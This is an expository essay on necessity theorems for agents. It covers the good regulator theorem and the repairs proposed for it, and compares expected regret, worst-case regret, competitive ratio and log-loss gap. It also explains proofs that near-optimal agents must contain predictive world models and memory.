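# How the measure of near-optimality decides what an agent must contain

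## What does "nearly optimal" mean, and when is a structure forced?

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions, such as a thermostat, a chess program or an animal. Its policy is the rule that links its observations to its actions. Engineers usually start from a design and ask how well it will perform. A small group of results, called necessity theorems, goes from performance to internal structure instead. A necessity theorem proves that every agent that reaches a stated performance level on a stated class of tasks has a stated internal structure, such as a model of its environment or a memory of its past, however the agent came about. The structure is called forced because no agent can reach that level without it.

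As Nayebi (2026) points out in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, the classical results in control theory show that an optimal controller can work from a belief state, a running probability distribution over the possible states of the world. They don't establish the stronger claim that a belief state is necessary, so a controller without one might do equally well.

A common way to prove that a structure is necessary is to work out the best score an agent without it could get. Any agent that scores higher must then have the structure. The result depends heavily on which tasks count towards the score. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, an essay on when agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture, gives a simple example. If the only tasks are mazes without loops, a policy of keeping to the left-hand wall solves them all, so a perfect score reveals almost nothing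 about the solver. The result depends just as heavily on how one computes the score, and the oldest theorem of this kind shows how much can go wrong.

### The good regulator theorem

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970), the cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby set out to show that anyone who wants to control a system has to model it. Designers had treated model-making as one option among several. Conant and Ashby hoped the proof would also give neurology a theoretical basis, since the brain regulates its owner's survival.

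Their set-up has three parts. The system is in some state S, with a fixed probability for each state. The regulator produces a response R, which may depend on S and may involve chance. State and response together determine an outcome Z. Success means that the outcome varies as little as possible, and the measure of variation is Shannon entropy:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

The entropy of the outcome, H(Z), is zero if the outcome is always the same, and it grows as outcomes become less predictable. A regulator is optimal if no other regulator achieves a lower H(Z).

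To prove this, suppose that in some state an optimal regulator sometimes gives one response and sometimes another, and that the two lead to different outcomes. Shifting a little probability towards whichever outcome is already more common overall would make the distribution of outcomes more lopsided and so lower its entropy, which means the regulator was not optimal. All the responses an optimal regulator uses in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome. Choosing among them at random achieves nothing, so we can keep a single response for each state. This gives a mapping from states to responses, which Conant and Ashby call a model of the system.

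That is a very weak sense of "model". The theorem also does not cover every good regulator, because a regulator that randomizes among equally good responses is optimal without being a mapping. Conant and Ashby acknowledge this but dismiss such regulators as unnecessarily complex. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the 1970 paper does not strictly prove the claim in its title.

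A more serious problem is that the mapping can be constant. If a valve that is supposed to keep the flow in a pipe steady as the upstream pressure varies has rusted shut, the flow is zero at every pressure. The entropy of the outcome is then zero, so no regulator can do better, and the valve's response is a trivial function of the pressure. Under a literal reading of the theorem, the rusted valve is therefore a model of the water supply. Harwood (2024), in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, sees no sense in calling such a regulator a model, and Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) share this objection in *General agents contain world models*.

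Part of the problem is that entropy measures how steady the outcome is, not whether anyone wants it. Harwood repeats the example of a thermostat that scores very well because it holds a room at 350°F with near certainty.

According to Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), the 1970 argument shows that every optimal regulator without needless noise behaves like one that first works out the state of the system and then acts on it. The regulator itself may not work out the state, and in Conant and Ashby's mathematics it doesn't need to, because it observes the state directly. Wentworth first repaired the theorem by replacing entropy with expected utility and giving the regulator only partial data about the state. The simplest optimal regulator then acts as a function of the posterior, which is the probability distribution over states given the data. This result is better, but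 it still only shows that the regulator behaves as if it computed the posterior.

### In the policy or in the memory

A theorem can force information in two senses. At the policy level, an outsider who knows that the agent meets the performance level can work out the information by querying the policy. To learn how often a certain action leads from one state to another, the outsider gives the agent a goal with two incompatible branches. In one, the transition happens at most k times in n attempts, and in the other it happens more than k times. The agent's first action commits it to one branch, and a capable agent will tend to pick the likelier one. As k rises from zero to n, the choice switches when k is close to n times the true probability. Repeating this for every state and action gives a world model, which is an estimate of the probability that each action leads from one state to another.

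Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, showed that this kind of reconstruction also works on agents that randomize, and extended it to worlds that the agent sees only in part. However, if every state produces the same observation, the optimal policies may not depend on the transition probabilities, and then questioning the agent cannot recover them.

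At the memory level, the claim is about what the agent keeps of its history and bases its actions on. Nayebi writes this memory as M = f(h), where h is the full history and the policy has access to h only through M. The function f may merge many histories into one memory state. A memory-level theorem shows that certain mergers reduce performance too much, because if two histories require different actions and the agent cannot tell them apart, it will act wrongly after at least one of them.

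Wentworth's second repair of the good regulator theorem is a clear example of this. The regulator receives some data, keeps a summary M, and loses the rest. More data then determines which problem it has to solve or, in Wentworth's phrase, which game it is playing. It must act on M and the new data alone. Assume that it plays optimally, that it stores as little as it can, and that the games are varied enough for any two different posteriors to call for different play in at least one of them. If two sets of early data gave different posteriors but the same summary, the regulator would play identically in some game where it should play differently, so it would not be optimal. If they gave the same posterior but different summaries, it would be storing a distinction it never uses, so its storage would not be minimal. The summary must therefore match the posterior one for one, up to a choice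 of encoding. The variety of games rules out a constant policy, since a regulator that faced only one game would need to remember only what that game requires.

Neither sense of "forced" shows how an agent computes. A look-up table with one row giving the action for each sequence of observations can match the behaviour of any policy over a finite time, so performance alone cannot distinguish the table from a planner. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* proposes a cap on the length of the agent's description, which would exclude most tables because the number of rows grows exponentially with time. That may well be a reasonable assumption about real systems, but it is an extra one, and it doesn't specify how well the agent scores.

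"Model" can also be defined so broadly that everything has one. Virgo and colleagues prove that whenever an agent keeps itself and its environment within some desired set of states, an observer can consistently interpret the agent as having beliefs about the environment, updating them on its sensory input, and acting so that, according to those beliefs, the goal stays met. Their test case is a doorstop, which has a single internal state, so the belief the observer assigns to it never changes. The theorem also applies to a detective who rules out one suspect after another, whose assigned beliefs do change with the evidence. Virgo and colleagues acknowledge that some of the models are trivial. To find out what performance forces, it is more useful to ask which distinctions an agent has to draw than whether it has a model.

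### Four measures of a shortfall

Wentworth's proof requires the agent to be exactly optimal. Real agents rarely are, and a theorem that covers agents that only come close must define "close". Four measures are in common use. In the formulas below, c is a case (a situation or a goal), V(c) is the value the agent achieves in it, and B(c) is the benchmark, the best achievable value. The regret in a case is B(c) − V(c). Dividing the regret by the benchmark gives the normalized regret, δ(c) = 1 − V(c)/B(c).

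Expected regret, or average-case regret, weights each case by its probability μ(c):

Expected regret = Σ μ(c) · [B(c) − V(c)]

Worst-case regret needs no probabilities, only a set of cases, and takes the largest regret in it:

Worst-case regret = max over c of [B(c) − V(c)]

The competitive ratio comes from the study of algorithms that must act before they know what is coming. For costs, it is the largest ratio between what the algorithm pays and what the benchmark pays. For rewards it is easier to speak of the guaranteed share of the optimum:

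Guaranteed share = min over c of V(c)/B(c)

A guaranteed share of 0.9 and a worst-case normalized regret of 0.1 are the same condition.

The log-loss gap applies to predictors, which state probabilities where a controller would act. Given an input x, the predictor assigns probability Q(y|x) to each outcome y, while the true probability is P(y|x). If y then happens, the predictor's log loss is −ln Q(y|x), which is small if it thought y likely and very large if it thought y nearly impossible. The gap is how much more the predictor loses on average than the true distribution would:

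Log-loss gap = Σ μ(x) Σ P(y|x) · ln[P(y|x)/Q(y|x)]

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, so the gap is an average KL divergence. The gap is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural.

Each formula involves three separate choices: what the benchmark is, whether the shortfall is a difference, a ratio or a logarithm, and whether to average over the cases or take the maximum. The familiar names each refer to a particular combination of these choices, but a theorist can combine them differently. Nayebi, for instance, averages the normalized regret, which is a proportion.

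The benchmark is the easiest of the three to overlook. Andrew, Barman and colleagues (2015), in *A Tale of Two Metrics*, studied problems in which an algorithm picks an action in every round and incurs one cost for the action and another for changing it. Researchers in machine learning judge such algorithms by regret, the difference between the algorithm's cost and that of the best single action held fixed throughout. Researchers in another branch of computer science use the competitive ratio, which divides the algorithm's cost by that of the best sequence of actions, where the action may change every round. Andrew and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do well by both standards. If its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, its competitive ratio cannot stay bounded, even when the costs are linear and the action is a single number. The conflict remains when both comparisons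 are differences, so it does not come from using a ratio. It comes partly from the different benchmarks and partly from timing, since researchers in the two fields make different assumptions about whether the algorithm sees the cost before it acts.

### A controller with a fault sensor

A small example shows how much the measures can differ. At each decision, a controller must either keep a machine running or shut it down. Shutting down is correct when the machine has a fault, which happens once in 10,000 decisions, and continuing is correct otherwise. A correct choice scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. A sensor always shows whether there is a fault, so the benchmark, a controller that always acts on the sensor, scores 1 with or without a fault.

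A controller that ignores the sensor shuts down with the same probability q in both cases, so its regret is q when the machine is sound and 1 − q when it is faulty.

Its expected regret is 0.9999q + 0.0001(1 − q), or 0.0001 + 0.9998q. The minimum is 0.0001, at q = 0, where the controller always continues and is wrong only when a fault occurs. Any controller with lower expected regret must therefore read the sensor.

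The worst-case regret is the larger of q and 1 − q, which is never less than 0.5. A coin flip achieves 0.5. A controller that cannot randomize has a worst-case regret of 1, because without the sensor it is certain to be wrong in one of the two cases. The guaranteed share of the optimum is the smaller of q and 1 − q, which is never more than 0.5. The difference and the ratio give matching answers here only because the benchmark is worth 1 in both cases.

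To compute the log-loss gap, suppose the system states the probability of a fault instead of choosing an action. Without the sensor, it must state the same probability r every time, and its average loss is −0.0001 ln r − 0.9999 ln(1 − r). This is smallest when r is the true frequency, 0.0001, which gives 0.00092 + 0.00010, or about 0.00102 nats. A predictor that uses the sensor has zero loss, so the gap is also about 0.00102 nats. A predictor that gave faults zero probability would have an infinite gap, even though the controller that acts as if faults were impossible has the lowest expected regret of any controller that ignores the sensor.

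| Measure | Best result without the sensor | How to get it | Level that forces use of the sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 0.0001 | Always continue | Below 0.0001 |
| Worst-case regret | 0.5 | Flip a coin | Below 0.5 |
| Guaranteed share of the optimum | 0.5 | Flip a coin | Above 0.5 |
| Log-loss gap | About 0.00102 nats | Always put the chance of a fault at 1 in 10,000 | Below about 0.00102 nats |

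Which sensorless controller is better also depends on the measure. Always continuing has an expected regret of 0.0001 and a worst-case regret of 1. The coin flip has 0.5 for both, so its expected regret is 5,000 times higher but its worst-case regret is half as large. The coin flip matters because 0.5 is the lowest worst-case regret a controller can guarantee without a sensor.

Changing the benchmark changes the answer again. The machine-learning tradition compares the controller with the best fixed action, which here is to continue. A controller that always continues therefore has an expected regret of zero, and no demand for low regret forces it to read anything. Conant and Ashby's entropy gives odder results. If the outcome is whether the choice was right, a controller that reads the sensor and always does the opposite has zero entropy, the same as the perfect controller. If the outcome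 is whether the machine is running, the controller that always continues also has zero entropy.

The thresholds in the table concern the policy. An outsider could confirm that a controller uses the sensor by feeding it each reading in turn and watching whether its behaviour changes. If the sensor instead shows its reading briefly, a moment before the decision, and then turns off, the same thresholds apply to memory. A controller that beats any of the four levels must then have kept some information about the reading until it acts.

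The level of regret also determines how much the controller must use the sensor. Let a be the share of faults at which the controller shuts down. Its expected regret is then at least 0.0001(1 − a), and exactly that if it never raises a false alarm. An expected regret of 0.00009 is low enough to prove that the controller reads the sensor, but a controller that misses nine faults in ten can still achieve it. Proving from the average alone that the controller catches at least nine in ten requires an expected regret of 0.00001 or less. A worst-case regret of 0.1 proves the same thing, however rare the fault is.

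## What must an agent contain if its regret is small on average?

An agent with low expected regret must hold enough information to get most of the clear-cut questions in its evaluation right. Nayebi proved this by turning each prediction test into a choice between two incompatible bets. An agent that picks the worse bet loses value, and it loses more when the odds strongly favor the other bet. A small average loss therefore limits how often the agent can be wrong in those cases. Richens and colleagues had earlier assumed that the agent has low regret on every goal and never randomizes, but Nayebi's theorems need neither assumption.

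### What a wrong bet costs

Suppose an agent must choose between two actions, L and R, which succeed with probabilities u(L) and u(R). The benchmark always takes the better one. If the agent takes the worse one with probability w, it loses w times the difference between them, so its normalized regret is

δ = w · |u(L) − u(R)| / max[u(L), u(R)]

In a bet on a single event, L succeeds if the event happens and R succeeds if it doesn't, so the two probabilities add up to 1. The margin m is the distance between the event's probability and one half. The better bet then succeeds with probability ½ + m and the worse one with probability ½ − m. They differ by 2m, and dividing by ½ + m gives the betting lemma:

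δ = w · 4m/(1 + 2m)

An event with probability 0.9 has a margin of 0.4. If an agent bets the wrong way on it 10% of the time, the agent wins with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, while the benchmark wins with probability 0.9. The normalized regret is 1 − 0.82/0.9, or about 0.089, which matches the lemma's value of 0.1 × 1.6/1.8.

If the event had a probability of 0.51 instead, the same 10% error rate would produce a regret of only about 0.004, and at exactly even odds it would produce none. An outsider can therefore infer very little from low regret about how an agent bets when the odds are nearly even.

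On clear-cut tests it tells them a lot. Choose a minimum margin γ and define

c(γ) = 4γ/(1 + 2γ)

Here c(γ) is the regret from making the wrong bet with certainty on a test with margin γ. A wrong bet causes more regret when the margin is larger, so on any test with a margin of at least γ, the probability of a wrong bet is at most δ/c(γ).

The same argument works for averages. Let δ̄ be the average regret over some distribution of tests, and let ρ be the share of those tests whose margin is at least γ. On those tests, the agent's average probability of betting wrongly is at most

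δ̄ / (ρ · c(γ))

With γ = 0.25, a test is clear-cut if the event's probability is at least 0.75 or at most 0.25, and c(γ) is 2/3. If clear-cut tests make up half the evaluation, an agent with an average regret of 0.01 bets wrongly on at most 3% of them. If they make up only 2%, the limit rises to 75%. At 1%, the formula gives a number above 1, so it sets no limit.

Nayebi describes whatever lets the agent get these bets right as a predictive world model. This model only has to settle many yes-or-no questions about what will follow from the agent's actions, and nothing so far requires the agent to hold any probabilities.

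### Recovering the transition probabilities

When the agent can see the full state of its environment, its bets do yield numbers. The tests are the two-branch goals from the previous section, where the agent's first action commits it to either "at most k" or "more than k" successes in n attempts at a transition. There is one goal for each threshold k from 0 to n. Here n is the goal depth and p is the transition's true probability.

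Only that first action matters. The goal has no deadline, and the theorem assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other. Even an agent that acted at random after its first action would eventually complete the n attempts, and nothing it did would change each attempt's chance of success.

The number of successes follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. "More than k" is the better bet while k is below the median of that distribution, and "at most k" is at least as good from there on. A perfect agent switches at the median, which is never more than 1 away from np. An outsider can therefore count the thresholds at which the agent chooses "more than k" and divide by n. For an agent that randomizes, the outsider adds up probabilities instead:

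p̂ = (1/n) · [Σ Pr(agent chooses "more than k") − ½]

The sum runs over all the thresholds. To see how far p̂ can be from p, Nayebi splits the thresholds into two groups. Near the median the two bets are almost equally good, so the agent can choose either at little cost, and the proof assumes the worst about all of these choices. Fortunately there aren't many of them. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much probability can lie far from the mean, shows that at most about 2t√(np(1−p)) thresholds have a margin below γ, where

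t = √[(1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)]

At all the other thresholds a wrong bet costs at least c(γ), so the average regret limits how many wrong bets there can be. Adding the two groups, dividing by n and averaging over every combination of state, action and next state gives the error bound:

average |p̂ − p| ≤ t/√n + δ̄/c(γ) + a term of order 1/n

The average regret δ̄ weights every combination of state, action, next state and threshold equally. The bound holds for any γ between 0 and 1/2, so we can choose the value that gives the best result. A larger γ raises the first term and lowers the second.

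With γ = 0.25, t is about 1.73. For an average regret of 0.01, the first two terms add up to about 0.19 when n is 100 and about 0.03 when n is 10,000. Nayebi points out that the bound tightens as goals get deeper, because an agent that succeeds at long tasks needs more precise estimates. However, only the first term shrinks with depth, while the regret term stays at 0.015 in this example.

An example shows that this isn't just slack in the proof. Suppose an agent switches from one bet to the other at n(p + 0.01) instead of np. If n is very large, the agent bets wrongly at about 1% of the thresholds, and almost all of those bets are nearly certain to fail. Its average regret is then about 0.01, and the outsider's estimate of p is also off by 0.01. Deeper goals would not expose the error any further, so only lower regret can guarantee a better model.

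At the other extreme, when n is 1, the bound is useless because it exceeds 1, the most that any estimate of a probability can be wrong by. Nayebi connects this with the weakness of the good regulator theorem, where a constant response could be optimal. A useless bound doesn't prove that such agents can do without a model, but Richens and colleagues had shown separately that an agent can be optimal for immediate outcomes while its policy reveals nothing about the transition probabilities. In an experiment, they had also recovered an accurate model, on average, from agents that failed completely at some goals. Nayebi's theorem covers those agents, which theirs did not.

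The recovered model covers what happens if the agent takes an action, as long as choosing the action amounts to intervening on the environment. It doesn't cover counterfactuals, meaning what would have happened if the agent had acted differently on the same occasion. Nayebi gives an example with a hidden fair coin. In one world, the next state equals the coin, whatever the agent does. In the other, the next state equals the coin if the agent takes action 0 and the opposite if it takes action 1. Both actions lead to state 1 half the time in both worlds, so no bet on transitions can distinguish the worlds. But if the agent took action 0 and reached state 1, action 1 would have led to state 1 in the first world and state 0 in the second. An agent can have zero regret on all the transition goals without any information about which world it is in.

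### When the agent sees only part of the state

Richens and colleagues left open the case where the agent sees only part of the state. This case is harder because several hidden states may produce the same observation but lead to different futures, so the agent's bets no longer isolate a single transition probability.

Nayebi solves this by asking for predictions of observations instead of hidden transition probabilities. A test now consists of a fixed sequence of actions and a set of observation sequences that count as success. The predictive state of a history h is the full list of each test's probability of success after h. The idea comes from research on predictive state representations, which describe a system entirely by what would happen in possible experiments on it.

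The agent bets by outputting a "report bit", which is L if it expects the test to succeed and R if it expects the test to fail. The bit doesn't affect the environment, which runs through the fixed actions, and the agent wins if its report was right. The same limit on wrong bets in clear-cut tests holds, except that the average now covers histories as well as tests.

The main new result concerns memory. Suppose two histories end in the same observation, so the agent can distinguish them only by memory, and some test succeeds with probability at least ½ + γ after the first and at most ½ − γ after the second. If the agent's memory is the same after both, it must report L with the same probability q after both. It is then wrong with probability 1 − q after the first and q after the second, which averages to one half whatever q is. Each wrong bet adds at least c(γ) to the regret, so the agent's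 average regret over the pair is at least c(γ)/2.

This is the no-aliasing theorem ("aliasing" means treating two different histories as the same). If the evaluation draws pairs of histories and tests at random, and a share A of the draws combines a merged pair with a test that calls for opposite confident bets, then

average regret ≥ A · c(γ)/2

Suppose a machine has a warning light that flashes once and then goes dark. The machine breaks down within the hour with probability 0.9 after a flash and 0.1 otherwise, so the forecast depends on whether the light flashed earlier. The margin is 0.4, so c(γ) is about 0.89, and an agent that forgets the flash has a regret of at least 0.44 times A. If the relevant pair and test come up in 1% of draws, this minimum regret is 0.0044. An average regret of 0.001 would then prove that the agent at least sometimes remembers the flash. If they come up once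 in 100,000 draws, the minimum is 0.0000044, and an agent with an average regret of 0.001 may well have forgotten the flash.

Nayebi suggests drawing each pair by taking one history from the evaluation distribution and then a second that ends in the same observation. A history that rarely occurs will therefore rarely appear in a pair.

The theorem doesn't specify what form the memory takes. A belief state from classical control theory would distinguish the two histories, but for this test a single bit recording the flash would work as well. As the tests become more varied, the memory has to preserve more such distinctions and comes closer to the full predictive state.

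### From the side of one half to the size of a probability

However varied the tests are, they may never require the agent to represent exact probabilities. All the bets so far have been fair, meaning that the agent wins the same amount for being right either way, so the best choice depends only on whether the event's probability is above or below one half. Nayebi gives a counterexample that shows how much this can leave out.

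Suppose a hidden coin lands once, before the agent's first observation. That observation is the same however the coin lands. With probability r, which is greater than one half, the agent will see 0 at every later step. Otherwise it will see 1 at every later step. Its actions don't affect what it sees. Any test the agent faces at the start therefore has a success probability of 0, 1 − r, r or 1. The best bet is always to report success if a run of zeros would count as success, and failure otherwise.

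This rule is the same for r = 0.6 and r = 0.99. An agent can bet perfectly on every test while holding no information about r except that it is more than one half. Even an outsider who asked the agent about every test could not recover the predictive state.

The fully observed theorem avoids this problem because the agent there can repeat the same action in the same state. Whether a transition happens more than 700 times in 1,000 is also a fair bet, but the side more likely to win depends on whether the transition's probability is above or below roughly 0.7. A series of such bets with different thresholds can therefore show how large the probability is. This method doesn't work for the hidden coin because it lands only once.

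To recover the size of a probability without repetition, one has to vary the odds of a bet. A bet at threshold λ is like a choice between a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens and a ticket that pays λ for certain, where saying yes means taking the first ticket. Yes is the right answer if the event's probability p is above λ, and no is right if it is below. The regret from a wrong answer is the distance between p and λ. Nayebi uses K evenly spaced thresholds between 0 and 1 and estimates p as the agent's average probability of saying yes across them.

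With ten thresholds, at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, a perfect agent in the world with r = 0.6 would say yes to six bets on a run of zeros. In the world with r = 0.99 it would say yes to all ten. The estimates are 0.6 and 1, so an outsider can now tell the two worlds apart. For agents that are not perfect, Nayebi proved that

average (p̂ − p)² ≤ 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²)

where δ̄ is now the average normalized regret over all the threshold bets.

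The error appears squared because the mistakes that are easiest to make also lose the least. An agent that switches from yes to no at p + e instead of at p gives wrong answers only at thresholds between those two points, and each wrong answer loses at most e. With many thresholds, the average loss is about e²/2. Reducing the guaranteed error tenfold therefore requires regret a hundred times smaller. An average regret of 0.01 still allows a typical error of about 0.14. In the fully observed case with very deep goals, the same regret allowed an error of only about 0.01, because many repetitions turned a slightly misplaced threshold into an almost certain loss.

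Statisticians have long known this link between thresholds and squared error from the study of scoring rules, which grade probability forecasts. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster can do no better than stating the true probability, and strictly proper if every other statement does worse. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) sets out Mark Schervish's 1989 result that essentially every proper rule is a weighted mixture of bets at single thresholds, and that the rule is strictly proper if nearly every threshold has some weight. Fair bets put all the weight on one half, so they can't determine a probability. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) works out the integral to show that equal weight on all thresholds gives the Brier score, which is the squared error of the forecast.

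Weighting all thresholds equally works poorly for very small probabilities. With 100 evenly spaced thresholds, the lowest is 0.005, so a perfect agent could answer every bet identically whether the chance of a fault was 1 in 10,000 or 40 in 10,000. The logarithmic score weights each threshold λ by 1/[λ(1−λ)], which grows without limit as λ approaches 0 or 1, as *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) notes.

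The outsider can also use threshold bets to recover the dynamics of a partly hidden world. If d tests are enough to summarize the predictive state, the outsider offers the agent threshold bets on these tests after d different histories, and then on the same tests preceded by one more action and observation. The outsider arranges the answers in matrices, and can then calculate how each new action and observation changes the agent's correct predictions.

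The regret has to be extremely low for this to work, because the calculation inverts one of the matrices and so can magnify small errors. With ten tests, five actions and ten observations, Nayebi's guarantee requires an average regret of at most about 0.000025, even if the inverse matrix has a norm of 1 and so doesn't magnify errors. If some of the histories lead to nearly the same predictions, the inverse has a larger norm and the regret must be even lower.

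### How much the tests contribute

These theorems hold for any kind of agent, but they depend on a family of tests that Nayebi designed for the purpose. In the fully observed case, the evaluation tests every transition at every threshold equally often, which few real tasks do. A delivery robot with an excellent record has low regret on deliveries, but it may not have low regret on bets about how often a certain turn leads to a certain corridor. To apply the theorem, someone would have to test the robot on such bets or show that its ordinary work is an equivalent test.

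For the partly observed case, Nayebi assumes that the evaluation is non-degenerate, meaning that enough of the tests are clear-cut and that these include both tests likely to succeed and tests likely to fail. If too few tests were clear-cut, most bets would be near coin flips and any agent would have low regret. If the clear-cut tests were all likely to succeed, an agent that always reported success could do very well while remembering nothing, much like the controller that never shuts its machine down.

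The fully observed theorem has no such condition, and it has the same problem in large worlds. In a world with 100 states, the probabilities of moving from a given state to each possible next state add up to 1, so the average transition probability is 0.01. An agent that always bets on "at most k" is wrong only at thresholds below the median, which on average make up about 1% of all thresholds when the goals are deep. Its average regret is therefore no more than about 0.01, although it has no information about any transition. The theorem is still correct for this agent, since estimating every probability as roughly zero also gives an average error of about 0.01. But average regret has to be well below one divided by the number of states before the theorem implies that the agent contains much of a world model.

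The report bit is the assumption most open to objection. Nayebi argues that adding it loses no generality, since any agent can commit internally to one of two plans before it acts, and the bit leaves the environment unchanged. That is true of the environment, but the bit changes what the agent is good at. An agent with low regret on these bets is, by assumption, good at answering questions about the future, so it is not very surprising that it must carry predictive information. The more interesting claim would be that agents that act without answering questions must carry it too.

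*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) proves a result of this kind using ordinary actions. The agent faces several versions of an environment and never learns directly which one it is in. If two versions require different actions in the same state, and every near-optimal policy is reasonably likely to pass through that state, the agent's memory there must differ between the versions. This result doesn't need the report bit, but it assumes that the agent is near-optimal in every version and for every goal, which is a much stronger condition than low average regret.

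They also trained agents in two versions of a small maze with a T-junction, one of which had the up and down controls swapped. When the agents first reached the junction, they had no evidence about the controls, and a simple classifier given their internal states could identify the version no better than chance. After agents with memory had tried one arm and come back, the classifier was right 97% to 100% of the time. For an agent without memory, accuracy stayed at 50%.

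Nayebi's own conclusion is that predictive state, memory and the other structures are consequences of what the tasks demand. The tests decide which structure an agent needs, and some further results in the same paper make this concrete. Suppose the tests fall into separate blocks, such as questions about navigation and questions about handling objects. The probability of drawing a merged pair together with a test in block i that calls for opposite bets, when testing only within that block, is at most

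2δ̄ / (p(i) · c(γ))

where p(i) is the share of all tests that belong to the block. With an average regret of 0.001 and γ = 0.25, this limits such mergers to 0.6% of draws for a block that makes up half of the evaluation. For a block that makes up one test in a thousand, it gives no limit. Nayebi calls the result informational modularity. The term describes which distinctions the agent keeps, and one undivided memory that kept all of them would satisfy the theorem just as well as a set of separate modules.

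A similar argument applies when the environment switches between hidden regimes. If the same question has opposite confident answers in two regimes, and comes up often enough in both during evaluation, the agent's memory has to track which regime the agent is in. Nayebi compares such a memory to moods or bodily needs, which influence behaviour across many tasks at once. He limits the comparison to functional organization and takes no position on what emotions are.

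Finally, suppose two agents' regret on the same tests approaches zero, and their memories make only the distinctions that the clear-cut tests require. If the tests also cover every such distinction, the two memories must be the same up to a relabelling of their states, even if the agents differ completely in design and training. This holds only for the histories that the evaluation includes, and two agents that faced different tests could have quite different memories.

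## What more must it contain if the bound holds for every goal or every environment?

Under a worst-case bound, an agent cannot make up for doing badly on a few questions by doing well on the rest. The cases the bound covers determine how much more the agent must contain than it would under a bound on average regret. Researchers have proved necessity theorems for sets of goals, sets of known changes to the environment, and sets of environments that the agent can tell apart only by experience.

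### Every goal up to a given depth

Richens and colleagues build their goals from small parts. Each part requires the agent to take a certain action or reach one of a set of states, either now, at the next step or eventually. A goal may have several parts in sequence, and the number of parts is its depth, n. It may also allow alternatives. In one example, a maintenance robot must either carry out a fixed series of repairs or find an engineer and report the fault.

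An agent counts as competent to depth n, with failure rate δ, if for every goal of at most that depth, and from every possible starting state,

P(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) · P(best possible agent achieves it)

The bound caps the worst-case normalized regret at δ. With δ = 0.1, an agent must succeed at least 45% of the time at a goal that the best possible agent achieves 50% of the time.

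To recover the probability p of a transition, an outsider uses the either-or goals described earlier, in which the agent's first action commits it to "at most k" or "more than k" successes. Each attempt has two parts. First the agent goes to the right state and takes the action, and then the next state is either the intended one or some other. The opening action adds one part, so a goal of depth 101 contains 50 attempts.

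The best success probabilities of the two branches add up to 1. If the agent picks a branch that can succeed with probability u, the definition requires u ≥ (1 − δ)(1 − u), which means u ≥ (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). For δ = 0.1 this is about 0.474. The agent may therefore pick the worse branch only when its chance is between 0.474 and 0.5, which can happen only at thresholds close to the median number of successes. The threshold at which the agent switches gives an estimate p̂ with

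|p̂ − p| ≤ √[2p(1−p) / ((n−1)(1−δ))]

For a transition with probability one half and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 at a depth of 101 and at most 0.0075 at a depth of 10,001.

Deeper goals can reduce this error without limit, unlike in Nayebi's bound for average regret. The earlier agent that switched branches at p + 0.01 had low average regret at any goal depth. But on very deep goals its few wrong bets are almost certain to fail, so its worst-case regret is close to 1 and a worst-case bound rules it out.

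Even a weak worst-case bound therefore requires the policy to encode probabilities accurately if the goals are deep enough. For example, if an agent achieves only a tenth of the benchmark on its worst goal of depth 10,001, its policy must still encode a probability of one half to within about 0.022.

The proof also doesn't need the bound to hold for every goal. To recover one transition probability, the outsider uses only the either-or goals for that transition, one for each threshold. Each of these goals makes the agent go to the state in question and try the action there, even in parts of the environment it would otherwise seldom visit.

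The goals must have depth, however. If every goal depends only on the next state, an optimal agent just needs to know which action gives the best chance of reaching each set of target states. This ranking of actions can be the same whether two actions succeed 90% and 80% of the time or 2% and 1%. To prove that such an agent's policy puts no limit on any transition probability, Richens and colleagues imagine an environment in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is optimal there, whatever the probabilities are. Someone who sees only the policy can't rule out this environment, so any transition probability between 0 and 1 remains possible.

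### Rare transitions

The error bound is much less useful for rare transitions. At a depth of 101 and δ = 0.1, the estimate for a transition with probability 0.001 may be off by up to about 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself, so an estimate of zero would satisfy the bound.

The reason is that 50 attempts are too few. A transition with probability 0.001 never occurs in 95% of such series, so "at most k" is the better branch at every threshold. The same branch is better for any probability up to about 0.0138. Even an agent with zero regret would therefore make the same choices on these goals whether the transition's probability was 0.001, 0.01 or 0.

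Deeper goals reduce the allowed error, but slowly. For a transition with probability 0.001 and δ = 0.1, the depth has to reach about 2,200 before the allowed error is as small as the probability itself, and about 222,000 before it is a tenth of the probability. For the same relative error, the required depth is inversely proportional to the probability. Richens and colleagues also derive a tighter approximate bound for small δ and deep goals, but it applies only if the transition is likely to occur many times during the attempts.

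They conclude that agents with some regret or a limited horizon need only a sparse world model that covers the more common transitions. This goes slightly further than the theorem, which limits how wrong the recovered model can be but doesn't show that a competent agent could be that wrong. Their definition of competence also covers goals outside the family used in the proof. For one of these, the agent might have to choose between the rare transition and a similarly unlikely event, such as ten heads in a row from a fair coin. An agent that badly misjudged the probability of the rare transition could choose wrongly and lose most of its small chance of success. Whether such a goal exists depends on what else the environment contains.

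### Agents that break the worst-case bound

Richens and colleagues also tested agents that did not satisfy the paper's definition. They randomly generated an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. They trained ten agents on each amount of data, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour. To recover the agents' world models, they used a simplified procedure in which each agent chose, for instance, between a series of successes at some transition and a series of failures.

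The agents had a worst-case δ of 1 at every training size and goal depth, so the theorem's error bound is useless here. The recovered models were still fairly accurate on average. For agents with 10,000 steps of experience, the mean error fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.031 at depth 200, and stayed there up to depth 600. For agents with only 500 steps, it was 0.155 even at depth 600.

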